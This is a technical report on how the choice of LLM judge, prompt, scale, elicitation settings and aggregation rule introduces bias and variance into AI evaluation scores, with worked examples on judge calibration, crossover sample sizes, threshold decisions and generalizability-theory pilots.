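# Choosing judges, prompts and elicitation settings for AI evaluations when the measurement is biased and noisy

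## What an evaluation configuration is and how its score can be wrong

An AI evaluation measures some aspect of an AI system's behaviour, such as the share of customer complaints it answers acceptably. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, mark what it produces and report a summary of the marks. A short program can mark the answers when tasks have definite solutions. Advice, essays and case summaries have no answer key, and expert readers are expensive, so evaluators increasingly use a second language model, usually called a judge, to mark them.

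The reported score can depend enormously on the judge and how the evaluator sets it up. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings that workers had given to AI responses on tasks from their own occupations. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' estimates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Many of the set-ups are variants of one another, so we can't infer from this range how often judges are wrong in general, but two evaluators judging the same responses could report very different scores.

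An evaluation configuration is the full set of choices that turns a system's behaviour into a score: the judge model, the judge's prompt and scale, the settings under which the tested system runs, and the rule that combines many scores into one.

### From a question to a reported number

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an AI assistant drafts an acceptable reply to a customer complaint. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers most of the decisions that follow. It is a guide from NAAIMES, an international network whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

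The evaluator first chooses which items to use, here the complaints, and how many. They then choose the elicitation settings, which cover everything about how the assistant runs: its prompt, tools, scaffold (the software that calls the model in a loop and passes it the results of its actions), token budget and number of attempts at each complaint. The company serving the model is an easily overlooked setting. NAAIMES warns that two companies serving the same underlying model may deliver materially different capabilities, and that outputs vary between runs even with sampling randomness set to zero. Changing the elicitation settings changes the replies, whereas the remaining choices affect only the marks those replies receive.

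The judge then reads the replies. Someone has to choose the judge model, the wording of its instructions, the scale (pass or fail, or a grade), whether it sees example ratings, and whether it reads replies one at a time or several together. Lyu and Thompson compared set-ups that differed in all of these except the scale, and also in whether the judge had extra training on human ratings.

The last part of the configuration is the aggregation rule. A plain average is the most common, but an evaluator can also report the share of scores above a threshold, or give credit if any of several attempts succeeds. The choice can change how far a judge appears to differ from human raters. In Lyu and Thompson's data, which use a nine-point scale with 7 as the lowest acceptable score, one judge built on the model GPT-OSS-120B scored responses only 0.12 points higher than the workers on average. But its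 scores bunched near the threshold, and the share of responses it rated acceptable was 17.3 percentage points higher than theirs. Mouzouni (2026) analyzes a different problem, with majority voting, in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*. Under majority voting, an evaluator samples many answers to one question and marks only the most frequent. If the answer a model gives most often is wrong, extra samples make the vote more stable but also more likely to settle on that wrong answer.

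### What the number is supposed to match

The estimand is the quantity the evaluation is meant to report, and θ is its true value. For the complaints assistant, θ might be the share of replies that an experienced support manager would send without edits. Defining θ this way involves choosing whose opinion counts. Lyu and Thompson explicitly choose workers with experience in the occupation as the target raters. They measure agreement with those workers and do not claim that there is an objective truth behind the ratings.

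The choice of estimand also determines which judge errors matter. If a worker scores five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the judge has the order exactly right and picks the same best summary. But its scores are useless for estimating the share of summaries that reach 7, which is three of five by the worker's scores and none by the judge's.

If the whole evaluation were run many times, the bias, b, would be the difference between the average result and θ. The variance, V, would be the mean squared distance of the results from their own average. More data reduces the variance but doesn't change a judge's systematic bias. Total error is the squared bias plus the variance, b² + V.

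To estimate θ from observed scores, an evaluator needs a measurement model, which is an assumption about how the scores relate to θ. The usual practice of averaging the judge's scores and attaching a margin of error assumes that each score equals θ plus noise that averages to zero, though few people write this down. If so, the mean of n scores converges to θ as n grows. If the judge systematically scores too high or too low, the mean converges to a different value.

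With pass/fail scores it is possible to say exactly what else. A judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly acceptable answers that it passes. Its specificity, q0, is the share of truly unacceptable answers that it fails. The passes come from two places, good answers rightly passed and bad answers wrongly passed, so the expected pass rate is

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·(1 − q0).

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this formula to argue that the plain average estimates the judge's own pass rate and is unbiased for θ only if the judge is perfect. The one exception is when an imperfect judge's wrong passes and wrong failures cancel. This happens at only one value of θ, so an evaluator would already have to know θ to rely on it.

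A judge's errors often partly cancel in the pass rate. For example, if 480 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, a judge with q1 = 0.825 and q0 = 0.80 passes 396 of the acceptable answers and 104 of the unacceptable ones, 500 in all. It mislabels 188 answers, but its pass rate is only two percentage points too high. On a better system, with 800 acceptable answers in 1,000, the same judge passes 660 + 40 = 700, which is ten points too low. On a weaker system, with 200 acceptable answers, it passes 165 + 160 = 325, which is 12.5 points too high. The bias b therefore depends on the system as well as the judge, so an evaluator can't measure it on one system and subtract it from another system's score.

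The judge's errors also shrink the gap between systems. The true gap between the strong and the weak system is 60 points, but the gap in the judge's scores is 37.5. The ratio, 0.625, equals q1 + q0 − 1, which is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. With uniform shrinkage like this, the better system still scores higher. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) treats this as the benign case, and treats as harmful the case where the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the two systems, because that distorts the gap in a way that adding tasks cannot fix.

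Estimating q1 and q0 requires a calibration set of m items that have both a human label and a judge score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the human labels alone give an estimate without judge bias but with high variance, because there are few of them, while the judge's scores alone give a precise but biased estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls the calibration set essential because it makes correction possible.

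The literature has no settled name for the systematic part of the error. Mouzouni calls it judge bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses "misspecified" for an estimator that assumes the wrong values for a judge's reliability, and derives a squared bias that stays constant as human labels are added, while the variance falls. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) and Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) discuss it under validity. These terms differ in scope, but they all involve a wrong assumption about how scores relate to the truth. This report calls the resulting error model-mismatch bias.

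### Configurations A and B

Suppose the assistant's true pass rate is θ = 0.48. The evaluator can choose between two configurations with the same elicitation settings but different judging.

In configuration A, the judge gives grades between 0 and 1, with mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.3. In configuration B, the judge gives a pass or fail, and the scores have mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.5. A's scores vary less, but B's mean is closer to the true value, with a bias of +0.02 compared with +0.08 for A.

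B could be the judge from the 1,000-answer example. A's bias could arise even if each grade looks reasonable. If the 48% of replies that are acceptable earn 0.75 on average and the other 52% earn 0.385, the mean score is 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.385 = 0.56. This is higher than the pass rate of 0.48 because judge A gives partial credit to replies that the manager would not send, while a pass rate counts them as zero.

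The standard error of a mean of n independent scores is the standard deviation divided by √n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Centred on each configuration's own mean, the intervals look like this:

| Replies scored (n) | Interval under A | Interval under B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.477 to 0.643 | 0.361 to 0.639 |
| 100 | 0.501 to 0.619 | 0.402 to 0.598 |
| 400 | 0.531 to 0.589 | 0.451 to 0.549 |
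| 10,000 | 0.554 to 0.566 | 0.490 to 0.510 |

A's interval stops containing the true value at about 55 replies, and B's at about 2,400. With 10,000 replies, both intervals are narrow and miss the true value, but A's error is four times as large as B's.

Calling the judge again on the same replies helps even less. Suppose differences between replies account for 0.05 of A's variance of 0.09, and the judge's inconsistency between calls accounts for the other 0.04. With 100 replies and one call each, the standard error is 0.030. Ten calls per reply cut the judge's contribution to 0.004 and the standard error to 0.023, so the interval tightens from 0.501–0.619 to about 0.514–0.606, but its centre is still 0.56. Mouzouni gives the general result that repeated calls don't correct a judge that systematically overrates wordy answers.

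A's scores are steadier partly because of the scale. Any pass/fail score with a mean near one half has a standard deviation near 0.5, while grades can cluster in the middle. An evaluator without human labels sees only the means and the spreads, so A looks like the better instrument, even though a worthless judge can also have a small spread. A judge that gave every reply 0.56, for example, would have none. In Lyu and Thompson's comparison, Llama-3.3-70B came close to this, with nearly constant scores. It expressed a preference in only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had ranked, and its mean was 0.91 points too high.

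### Whether an error is bias or variance depends on what repeats

The definitions of b and V both imagine repeating the evaluation, but we have not yet specified which parts are redone each time. The same error can count toward either b or V, depending on that choice.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider confidence intervals because they include the variance from sampling the questions, whereas benchmark accuracy treats the questions as the same in every repetition. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

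The same is true of prompt wording. Running one judge prompt repeatedly shows how inconsistent the judge is under that wording, but not how its scores would change under another. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that is deterministic once the phrasing is fixed. Repeated scoring gives it a reliability of exactly 1, though its scores may shift with every paraphrase of the instructions. The paper's remedy is to score each of 210 responses under three paraphrases, which reveals the shift but, with so few phrasings, measures it only roughly.

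*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of judge changes a score. Five models judged one another on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions scored from 1 to 10. The weakest of the five, Qwen 2.5 7B, got 8.39 from Llama 3.3 70B, 8.02 from itself, 7.16 from Gemini 3 Flash, 6.09 from GPT-5.2 and 5.99 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, for an average of 7.13. Always using the Llama judge therefore biases Qwen's score upward by 1.26 points relative to the panel. Drawing one of the five judges at random for each evaluation removes the bias relative to the panel, because the judges' offsets from the average sum to zero. Each judge still scores the same way, so the offsets now add variance, with a standard deviation of about 0.97 points.

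Drawing judges at random does not reduce a bias that all five share. Zhu and colleagues use the panel's average as their reference and state that any shared bias is absorbed into that average and so goes undetected.

Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random draws, and judge and temperature as fixed choices, because people pick their judges deliberately. He then simulated an evaluator who accounts only for the sampling of items. The evaluator used scores from a single judge and prompt on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and the target was the average over three judges and five prompts. Nominal 95% intervals covered this target reasonably well at 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time at 2,000. The shortfall reflects only the difference between one configuration and the average of all fifteen, and doesn't include any error common to them all.

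Configuration A's error of 0.08 can be split in the same way. Suppose its judge belongs to a pool of similar judges whose average score on these replies is 0.53. Then 0.03 of the error is this judge's distance from the pool's average, which an evaluator could count as variance and reduce by using several of the judges. The other 0.05 is the gap between the pool's average and the system's true pass rate of 0.48. That gap would remain even if the evaluator used every judge in the pool, and the evaluator could detect it only with labels from outside the pool.

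## Choosing by variance and choosing by total error

An evaluator who selects by variance alone picks the candidate configuration with the smallest standard error. Selecting by total error also requires an estimate of the bias, which usually means paying people to label answers. The labels are worth buying only if the two rules would pick different configurations. That depends mostly on how many items the evaluator scores and what they will use the score for.

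### Squared bias plus variance

Let T be the reported score and μ its average over many repetitions of the evaluation. The error T − θ has a random part, T − μ, and a systematic part, μ − θ, which is the bias b. Squaring their sum gives

(T − θ)² = (T − μ)² + 2b(T − μ) + b².

When we average over the repetitions, the first term becomes the variance V. The middle term becomes zero, because b is constant and T − μ averages to zero. The mean squared error is therefore V + b², for any distribution of scores and any number of items.

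In the complaints example, configuration A has a bias of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.3 per reply, so its total error is 0.0064 + 0.09/n. Configuration B has a bias of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its total error is 0.0004 + 0.25/n.

| Replies scored (n) | Total error under A | Total error under B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0154 | 0.0254 |
| 27 | 0.0097 | 0.0097 |
| 100 | 0.0073 | 0.0029 |
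| 400 | 0.0066 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0004 |

The two total errors are equal when 0.16/n = 0.006, at about 27 replies. A is the better choice with fewer replies than that, and B is better with more. An evaluator who looks only at variance picks A at every n, because 0.09 is less than 0.25. Picking A gives 2.5 times the total error of B with 100 replies, and 6.5 times with 400.

In general, suppose configuration 1 has the smaller standard deviation per item, s₁, and configuration 2 has the smaller bias in absolute value. Their total errors cross at

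n* = (s₂² − s₁²) / (b₁² − b₂²).

If one configuration has both the smaller bias and the smaller variance, it has the lower total error at every n. If an item costs c₁ under one configuration and c₂ under the other, multiplying each s² by its cost in the same formula gives the budget at which they tie. For example, if B's judge cost four times as much per reply as A's, they would tie at a budget that buys about 152 replies under A or 38 under B.

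The crossover is very sensitive to the bias. If A's bias were 0.04 instead of 0.08, n* would be 133. At 0.03 it would be 320, and at 0.02 or less A would have the lower total error at every n. This sensitivity is a problem because the biases are the only part of the formula that the evaluator can't estimate from judge scores alone.

### Box and Draper's experimental designs

Statisticians studied this trade-off long before anyone used language models as judges. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, considered an experimenter who measures a response at N settings of some variable, such as temperature, and fits a straight line to the results. The experimenter wants the line to be accurate over a limited range, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, but can also measure outside it. The true relationship is a quadratic curve, so the line is always somewhat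 wrong. The experimenter must decide how widely to spread the measurements.

Spreading them widely pins down the slope of the line and so reduces the variance. But it also fits the line to a longer stretch of the curve, which makes it a worse approximation within the range of interest. Suppose the measurements lie symmetrically around the centre, at a mean squared distance c from it. The average squared error over the range, in units of the measurement variance divided by N, is then

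[1 + 1/(3c)] + a²[(c − 1/3)² + 4/45].

The first bracket is the variance and the rest is the squared bias. The number a measures how strongly the true relationship curves, relative to the sampling error. Box and Draper found the best spread, √c, for several balances between the two:

| Contributions to the error at the best design | Best spread (√c) |
|---|---|
| Variance only | unlimited |
| Variance four times the squared bias | 0.72 |
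| Variance and squared bias equal | 0.62 |
| Squared bias only | 0.58 |

When variance and bias matter equally, the best design is therefore close to the one that minimizes bias alone. Box and Draper suggested that an experimenter who has to simplify may do better to ignore sampling variation than bias.

Their formula also shows how much ignoring variance or bias increases total error. When the two contribute equally, the design that ignores variance has a total error only about 2% above the minimum. The design that ignores bias puts half of the measurements at each end of the range, which minimizes variance among designs that stay inside it, but its total error is more than three times the minimum. Even when variance contributes four times as much as bias, ignoring variance raises total error about 12% above the minimum, compared with about 51% for ignoring bias.

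The result depends on the geometry of fitting a line, so it does not imply that evaluators should simply pick the least biased judge. Starting from the least biased design, spreading the measurements further can at best halve the variance term, while the bias term eventually grows with the fourth power of the spread. The experimenter can also adjust the spread in tiny steps, and the best compromise happens to lie close to the least biased design. An evaluator choosing among a few judges cannot make such small adjustments. Each judge has its own bias and variance, and the two need not be related.

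Configurations A and B are a counterexample. With 14 replies, A's squared bias and variance are both about 0.0064, which is the situation Box and Draper considered typical. Choosing the less biased configuration would mean using B, whose total error with 14 replies is 42% higher than A's.

Box and Draper expected experimenters to choose a range over which bias and variance were roughly balanced, though they admitted this idea was not very precise. In a judged evaluation, bias increasingly outweighs variance as n grows: A's squared bias is about 7 times its variance at 100 replies and about 700 times at 10,000. Some later design theory keeps the two comparable by assumption. In *Jittering and Clustering*, for example, Wiens (2024) lets the largest permitted squared departure from the model shrink in proportion to 1/n, but a judge's bias does not shrink as n grows. In *Treating Bias as Variance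 for Experimental Design Purposes*, Draper and Guttman instead treat the bias as random, which resembles drawing a judge at random from a pool.

### What an estimator converges to when its model is wrong

An evaluator might choose the configuration with the most Fisher information instead of the one with the smallest raw standard error. Fisher information measures how sharply the data distinguish one value of θ from nearby values under an assumed model. If that model is right, no unbiased estimator can have a variance smaller than the inverse of the Fisher information, which is called the Cramér-Rao bound. Choosing this way relies on the measurement model being correct, because the information is calculated from it.

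*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) reviews what happens when that model is wrong. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. Even when the model is wrong, the estimate converges to a single value as the data accumulate, given some technical conditions. This value, called the pseudo-true value, brings the assumed distribution as close as possible to the real one, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average log ratio of the real probability to the assumed one). If an evaluator assumes that judge scores equal θ plus bell-shaped noise, the pseudo-true value is the judge's long-run mean, which is 0.56 for A and 0.50 for B.

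One of their examples shows all the parts of the error at once. An analyst wants to estimate the variance of some data and wrongly assumes that the mean is zero, so they average the squares. Suppose the true variance is 1 and the true mean is 0.5. The estimate converges to 1.25. With 100 data points, the mean squared error is 0.0925, made up of

- 0.02, which is the ordinary Cramér-Rao bound;
- 0.01 of extra variance, which comes from assuming the wrong mean;
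- 0.0625, which is the square of the gap between 1.25 and 1.

With 10,000 data points, the two variance terms fall to a total of 0.0003, but the 0.0625 remains. An analyst who used the ordinary bound would expect an error of 0.0002.

The sandwich formula, A⁻¹BA⁻¹, accounts for the extra variance. The letters are traditional and don't refer to configurations A and B. A is the average second derivative, or curvature, of one observation's log-likelihood at the pseudo-true value, and B is the average square of its slope. With one parameter, the variance of the estimate for large n is B/(A²n). If the model is right, B equals −A and the formula reduces to the ordinary bound, 1/(Bn). If the model is wrong, B and −A generally differ, so the variance that the evaluator calculates generally differs from the real one.

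Treating correlated scores as independent can put configurations in the wrong order even when there is no bias. Fortunati and colleagues describe a case where an analyst treats correlated data as independent, and the estimate still converges to the truth but the ordinary bound is too small. An evaluator makes the same mistake by counting repeated judge calls on one reply as separate replies. Suppose configuration A, with variances of 0.05 between replies and 0.04 between calls, can be used to score either 100 replies ten times each or 200 replies once each. If every score is treated as independent, the variances are 0.00009 and 0.00045, so repeated calls appear to give one-fifth the variance. The real variances are 0.00054 and 0.00045, so scoring 200 replies once each is better.

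A Fisher-information criterion can also favour a judge because it is biased. If the evaluator assumes a perfect pass/fail judge with pass rate p, the information in n answers is n/[p(1 − p)], which is lowest at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. By this formula, the most lenient judge in Lyu and Thompson's comparison, with a pass rate of 97.9%, provides nearly twelve times as much information per response as a judge that matches the workers' pass rate of 61.1%. The problem is the assumed model rather than Fisher information itself. If the model allows for judge errors, the information about θ is multiplied by J², where J is Youden's J, so a judge with J = 0 provides no information.

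Many authors treat the sandwich variance as a lower limit, the misspecified Cramér-Rao bound. *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound* (Khatib, Harel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some estimators that are unbiased for the pseudo-true value have a variance below it. In a version of the paper's counterexample with judges, five judges are unbiased and err independently, one with variance 0.01 and the others with variance 0.09. An evaluator who assumes they are equally reliable averages all five and gets a variance of 0.0148, which is also the misspecified bound. Using only the best judge would give 0.01. The sandwich formula therefore gives the variance of the estimator derived from the evaluator's assumed model, and a different estimator may have a lower variance.

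Real panels help even less, because their members don't err independently. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that judges' disagreements with human votes tend to occur together, and that a majority vote of five judges does not beat the best single judge.

Comparing the sandwich variance with the ordinary bound can show that a model is wrong. Wang, Tamir and Bush (2026), in *Analyzing Model Misspecification in Quantitative MRI*, made this comparison for a standard model of blood flow, using scans of two healthy volunteers. The variance of the estimates stayed close to the ordinary bound in the brain but was clearly above it in the kidney, possibly because the model assumes that blood entering a small region of tissue doesn't leave it.

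This check would miss the problem with judge A, though, because a constant offset does not change the spread of the scores. If the evaluator fits a mean and a standard deviation to independent judge scores, the sandwich variance of the mean equals the ordinary variance, however far the mean is from θ.

### When variance alone is enough

Selecting by variance gives the right answer when the difference in squared bias between two candidates, b₁² − b₂², is smaller than the difference in their variance at the planned n. The biases themselves can be large. For A and B the condition holds up to 26 replies, even though A's bias is large enough to mislead anyone who takes its score at face value.

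The clearest case is dividing a budget between more replies and more calls per reply while keeping the judge model, prompt, scale and aggregation rule fixed. If the rule is a plain average, the bias b is the same for every option. Under majority voting, extra calls can change the expected score. A new prompt or judge can also change it, and an evaluator has no reason to assume that two judges share a bias just because both are built on good models.

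Box and Draper's analysis includes a case of equal bias. With several variables, the true surface can curve upward in some directions and downward in others. If these curvatures sum to zero, the spread of the measurements no longer affects the bias in the designs they consider. A wider spread is then always better, as it is for an experimenter who cares only about variance.

An evaluator can also choose by variance after correcting the bias. Azriel (2021) argues this against Box and Draper's conclusion in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*. Ordinary least squares finds the line that best fits the curve at the places where the experimenter measured. If the measurements cluster at one end of the range, this line differs from the one that best fits the whole range, and more data will not remove the difference. Azriel instead weights each measurement by the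 inverse of how densely the design samples that part of the range. The estimate then converges to the line that best fits the whole range, its bias becomes negligible compared with its variance, and the evenly spread design that minimizes bias is no longer the best.

I find this a convincing reason to fix the estimator before choosing the design, but the textbook variance formula still doesn't apply. The variance in Azriel's formula includes a term for the distance between the best line and the true curve, because the measurements fall on different parts of the curve each time. Correcting a judge's scores with human labels also adds variance, so the evaluator has to compare variances after the correction, including the uncertainty from the labels.

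### Comparing two systems with the same judge

Choosing a judge by variance alone works when an evaluation only needs the difference between two systems and the judge is equally biased for both. If its scores are 0.08 too high for both, the error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other, leaving only variance. Many evaluations only need this difference, but judges' biases are not usually the same for every system.

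For two systems with true pass rates θ₁ and θ₂, the expected difference in scores is (θ₁ − θ₂) + (b₁ − b₂), which equals the true difference only if the biases are equal. The biases usually differ even when the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, because of the shrinkage by J. With such a judge, if J is positive, the expected scores still rank the systems in the right order and are equal when the true pass rates are equal.

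A judge that favours one system can fail at both. Suppose two systems each produce 60% acceptable answers, and the judge has sensitivity 0.825 for both. Its specificity is 0.80 for the first system but 0.70 for the second, perhaps because the judge and the second system come from the same developer and make some of the same mistakes. The judge passes 57.5% of the first system's answers and 61.5% of the second's. This four-point gap is entirely bias. With about 1,155 answers from each system, it equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and more data would strengthen the false finding. The first system's true rate of acceptable answers would have to be 6.4 points higher than the second's for the judge to pass both at the same rate.

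Real judges show this kind of favouritism. Zhu and colleagues had five judges score models on MT-Bench and found that three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen, the weakest model on the panel, tied for first when it was the judge. If each judge had only added its own constant to every score, all five would have ranked the models in the same order, apart from noise. Zhu and colleagues suggest that detailed, domain-specific rubrics may leave judges less room to favour their own style.

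A judge's bias can vary between systems even when the judge has no preference for a style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined judges on questions with known answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. The overstatement occurs because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of model and judge against true answers. Fiedler likewise considers comparisons more fragile than scores for a single model, since a correction that works for one model may not work for the other.

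So an evaluator should not assume that the judge's bias cancels when comparing two systems. The assumption is most plausible for two versions of one system with similar accuracy and style, and least plausible when the judge is related to one of the systems. Even with two similar versions, training the new one to write longer answers could change what the judge gets wrong. The evaluator can test the assumption by collecting human labels on a sample of both systems' answers.

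### When the loss is not squared error

Squared error penalizes a score that is 0.05 too high as much as one that is 0.05 too low, and it counts errors that would not change anyone's decision. Neither property suits every evaluation.

**Pass/fail thresholds.** Suppose a company may release the assistant only if its measured share of safe replies reaches a threshold t, and the true share is 0.48. The loss is now the chance of a wrong decision. Using a normal approximation, 100 replies and the same biases and standard deviations as before, we get:

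| Threshold (t) | Correct decision | Chance of error under A | Chance of error under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | release | below 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 0.52 | don't release | 91% | 34% |
| 0.60 | don't release | 9% | 2.3% |
| 0.70 | don't release | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

B is better for thresholds between 0.48 and 0.65. Outside this range, A is better for every n in this approximation, even though B has the smaller total error with 27 or more replies. When the threshold is 0.40, A's upward bias pushes the score further onto the correct side. When the threshold is above 0.65, A's bias isn't large enough to bring the score near it, and A's smaller variance makes a mistake less likely.

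The evaluator doesn't know θ, so they have to consider the values that seem plausible. Values close to the threshold usually deserve the most weight, because that is where a biased judge can most easily reverse the decision.

A common precaution is to require the whole 95% interval to lie above the threshold. With t = 0.52 and 100 replies, this reduces the chance of a wrongful release under A from 91% to 27%. But with 400 replies the chance rises to 76%, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. Under B the chance stays below 1% at both sample sizes. The precaution protects against noise but not bias, so a safety team that relied on it with a lenient judge would make wrongful releases more often as it collected more data.

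**Rankings.** If the evaluator only wants to know which system is better, a constant offset does no harm. Variance is a poor guide too, since dividing every score by ten cuts the variance by a factor of 100 but leaves the order unchanged. The useful quantity is the expected gap between the systems' scores divided by the standard deviation, provided the better system is expected to score higher. Suppose one judge's scores rise by 0.9 for each unit of true pass rate and have a standard deviation of 0.5, while another's rise by 0.3 and have a standard deviation of 0.25. The second judge has a quarter of the variance but needs 2.25 times as many items to separate two systems equally well.

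A judge that agrees with people more often on individual answers may still rank systems worse. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites earlier work on 48 judge set-ups in which quality on individual answers and quality at ranking systems could diverge. It also cites Brocai and Becker's finding that, in text ranking, disagreements concentrate on pairs of similar quality, which limits the damage to the overall order. The damage from a bias that consistently favours one system is not limited in this way.

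Some evaluators only need to identify the best few systems or answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies this task with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a hidden quality and makes the probability of winning a comparison depend on the difference in quality. The paper adds terms for features that might sway a judge, such as how elaborate an answer is and whether it appears first. It shows that comparison data alone cannot separate quality from the judge's bias about presentation. If elaborate answers win more often, they may be better or the judge may favor elaboration, and more comparisons by the same judge cannot show which is true. The paper tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for wordiness in cheap models and none in frontier models, so evaluators have to test the judge they plan to use.

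**Unequal losses from error.** Now let θ be the share of replies that contain dangerous advice, with the same numbers as before. Underestimating this share may be much worse than overestimating it. Suppose the loss is proportional to the size of the error, and each point of underestimation adds k times as much loss as a point of overestimation. With 100 replies, A almost never underestimates, while B does so about a third of the time. A has the smaller expected loss if k is above about 4.2. With 400 replies, B underestimates less often and by less, so A has the smaller expected loss only if k is above about 19.

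The direction of the bias also matters here, but total error doesn't reflect it because the bias is squared. If B's bias were −0.02 instead of +0.02, its total error would be the same. But with very many replies, nearly every estimate from B would be too low, and A would be the better choice for any k above 4.

Even so, choosing a judge because it errs in the safe direction is a poor way to be cautious. A's bias is +0.08 on this system but could be negative on another. A safer method is to remove as much bias as possible and then add a deliberate margin. If the estimate is unbiased and normally distributed, the best margin under this loss puts the reported figure at the k/(k + 1) quantile of the uncertainty about θ. For k = 4 this is the 80th percentile, or 0.84 standard errors above the estimate. Unlike a judge's bias, this margin shrinks as the evaluator collects more data.

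## Estimating variance and choosing by it

Choosing by variance or by total error requires an estimate of V. The usual estimate is the variance of the individual scores divided by n. This includes variation from which items the evaluator sampled and from any noise that differs from item to item, but it treats the judge and its prompt as fixed. To estimate how much those choices add to V, the evaluator has to vary them.

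### Running a pilot

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, is a method for doing this. It starts from the fact that a test score depends on more than the person taking it. A pupil's essay mark, for example, also depends on the question and the examiner.

The evaluator begins with a pilot that uses a crossed design, in which every judge scores every item under every prompt, preferably more than once. If each judge scored different items, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a judge was lenient or had happened to get good replies.

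For the complaints assistant, three judges might score the same 100 replies twice each under one prompt, which takes 600 calls. The evaluator then fits a mixed model, which is a regression that treats some of the influences on a score as random draws from a larger population. With only one prompt, the model is

score = overall mean + item effect + judge effect + item×judge effect + residual.

The item effect is high for a reply that all the judges score well, and the judge effect is a judge's average leniency. The item×judge effect is one judge's unusual leniency or harshness toward a particular reply, for instance if it marks down an apology that the other judges don't. The residual is whatever changes when the same judge scores the same reply again. If each judge scores each reply only once, the evaluator can't separate the residual from the item×judge effect.

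The variances of these effects are the variance components. Software usually estimates them by restricted maximum likelihood, but in a balanced pilot the calculation is mostly subtraction. Suppose the item×judge and residual components are both 0.02. Even if the three judges were equally lenient, their averages over the 100 replies would differ, with a variance of 0.02/100 + 0.02/200 = 0.0003. If the observed variance of the averages is 0.0043, the estimated judge component is 0.0043 − 0.0003 = 0.004. The item effects cancel because all three judges scored the same replies.

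Sometimes the subtraction gives a negative number, which is conventionally replaced with zero. Zhu and colleagues got such a zero for the differences between repeated answers by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench. They took this to mean that the differences are negligible compared with the noise in the scores, rather than absent.

The judge component is the hardest to estimate because the pilot has only three judges. If judges' averages follow a normal distribution, an observed variance of 0.0043 among them is compatible with a true variance anywhere from about 0.0012 to 0.17. Scoring more replies would barely help, since it wouldn't add judges. This is one reason Messing treats judges as a fixed set instead of estimating how judges in general vary. He finds a similar problem with prompts, where nominal 95% intervals from a pilot with only three wordings contain the target about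 80–90% of the time. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model, can correct this.

### Projecting other designs

Once the evaluator has the components, a design study (D-study) projects the variance that other numbers of items, judges and calls would give. It divides each component by the number of separate draws of that effect in the new design. Suppose the pilot gives components of 0.04 for items, 0.004 for judges, 0.02 for item×judge and 0.02 for the residual. With n items, k judges and r calls by each judge on each item, the projected variance is

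V = 0.04/n + 0.004/k + 0.02/(nk) + 0.02/(nkr).

Here are five ways to spend 400 calls:

| Design | From items | From judges | From item×judge and residual | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 100 items, 4 calls each | 0.0004 | 0.0040 | 0.00025 | 0.00465 |
| 1 judge, 400 items | 0.0001 | 0.0040 | 0.0001 | 0.0042 |
| 4 judges, 100 items | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 |
| 8 judges, 50 items | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |
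| 20 judges, 20 items | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0023 |

With one judge, V can't fall below 0.004 however many items the evaluator adds. The usual standard error leaves out this 0.004. For 400 items it is √(0.08/400) = √0.0002, or about 0.014, because a single judge's scores have a variance of 0.08. The true standard error is √(0.004 + 0.0002) = √0.0042, or about 0.065.

Going from one judge to four cuts the variance by 64%. If all the judges in the pool also share a bias of +0.08, this adds 0.0064 to the error of both designs, so the total error falls only 25%, from 0.0106 to 0.0079. The D-study still ranks the two designs correctly because the bias is the same for both. But choosing by variance alone would be a mistake if the evaluator could instead use a judge from another pool, with the same variance components and a shared bias of 0.02. One such judge on 400 items has a total error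 of 0.0046, well below the 0.0079 of the four-judge design, although its variance is nearly three times as large. The evaluator needs human labels to detect the difference in bias between the pools.

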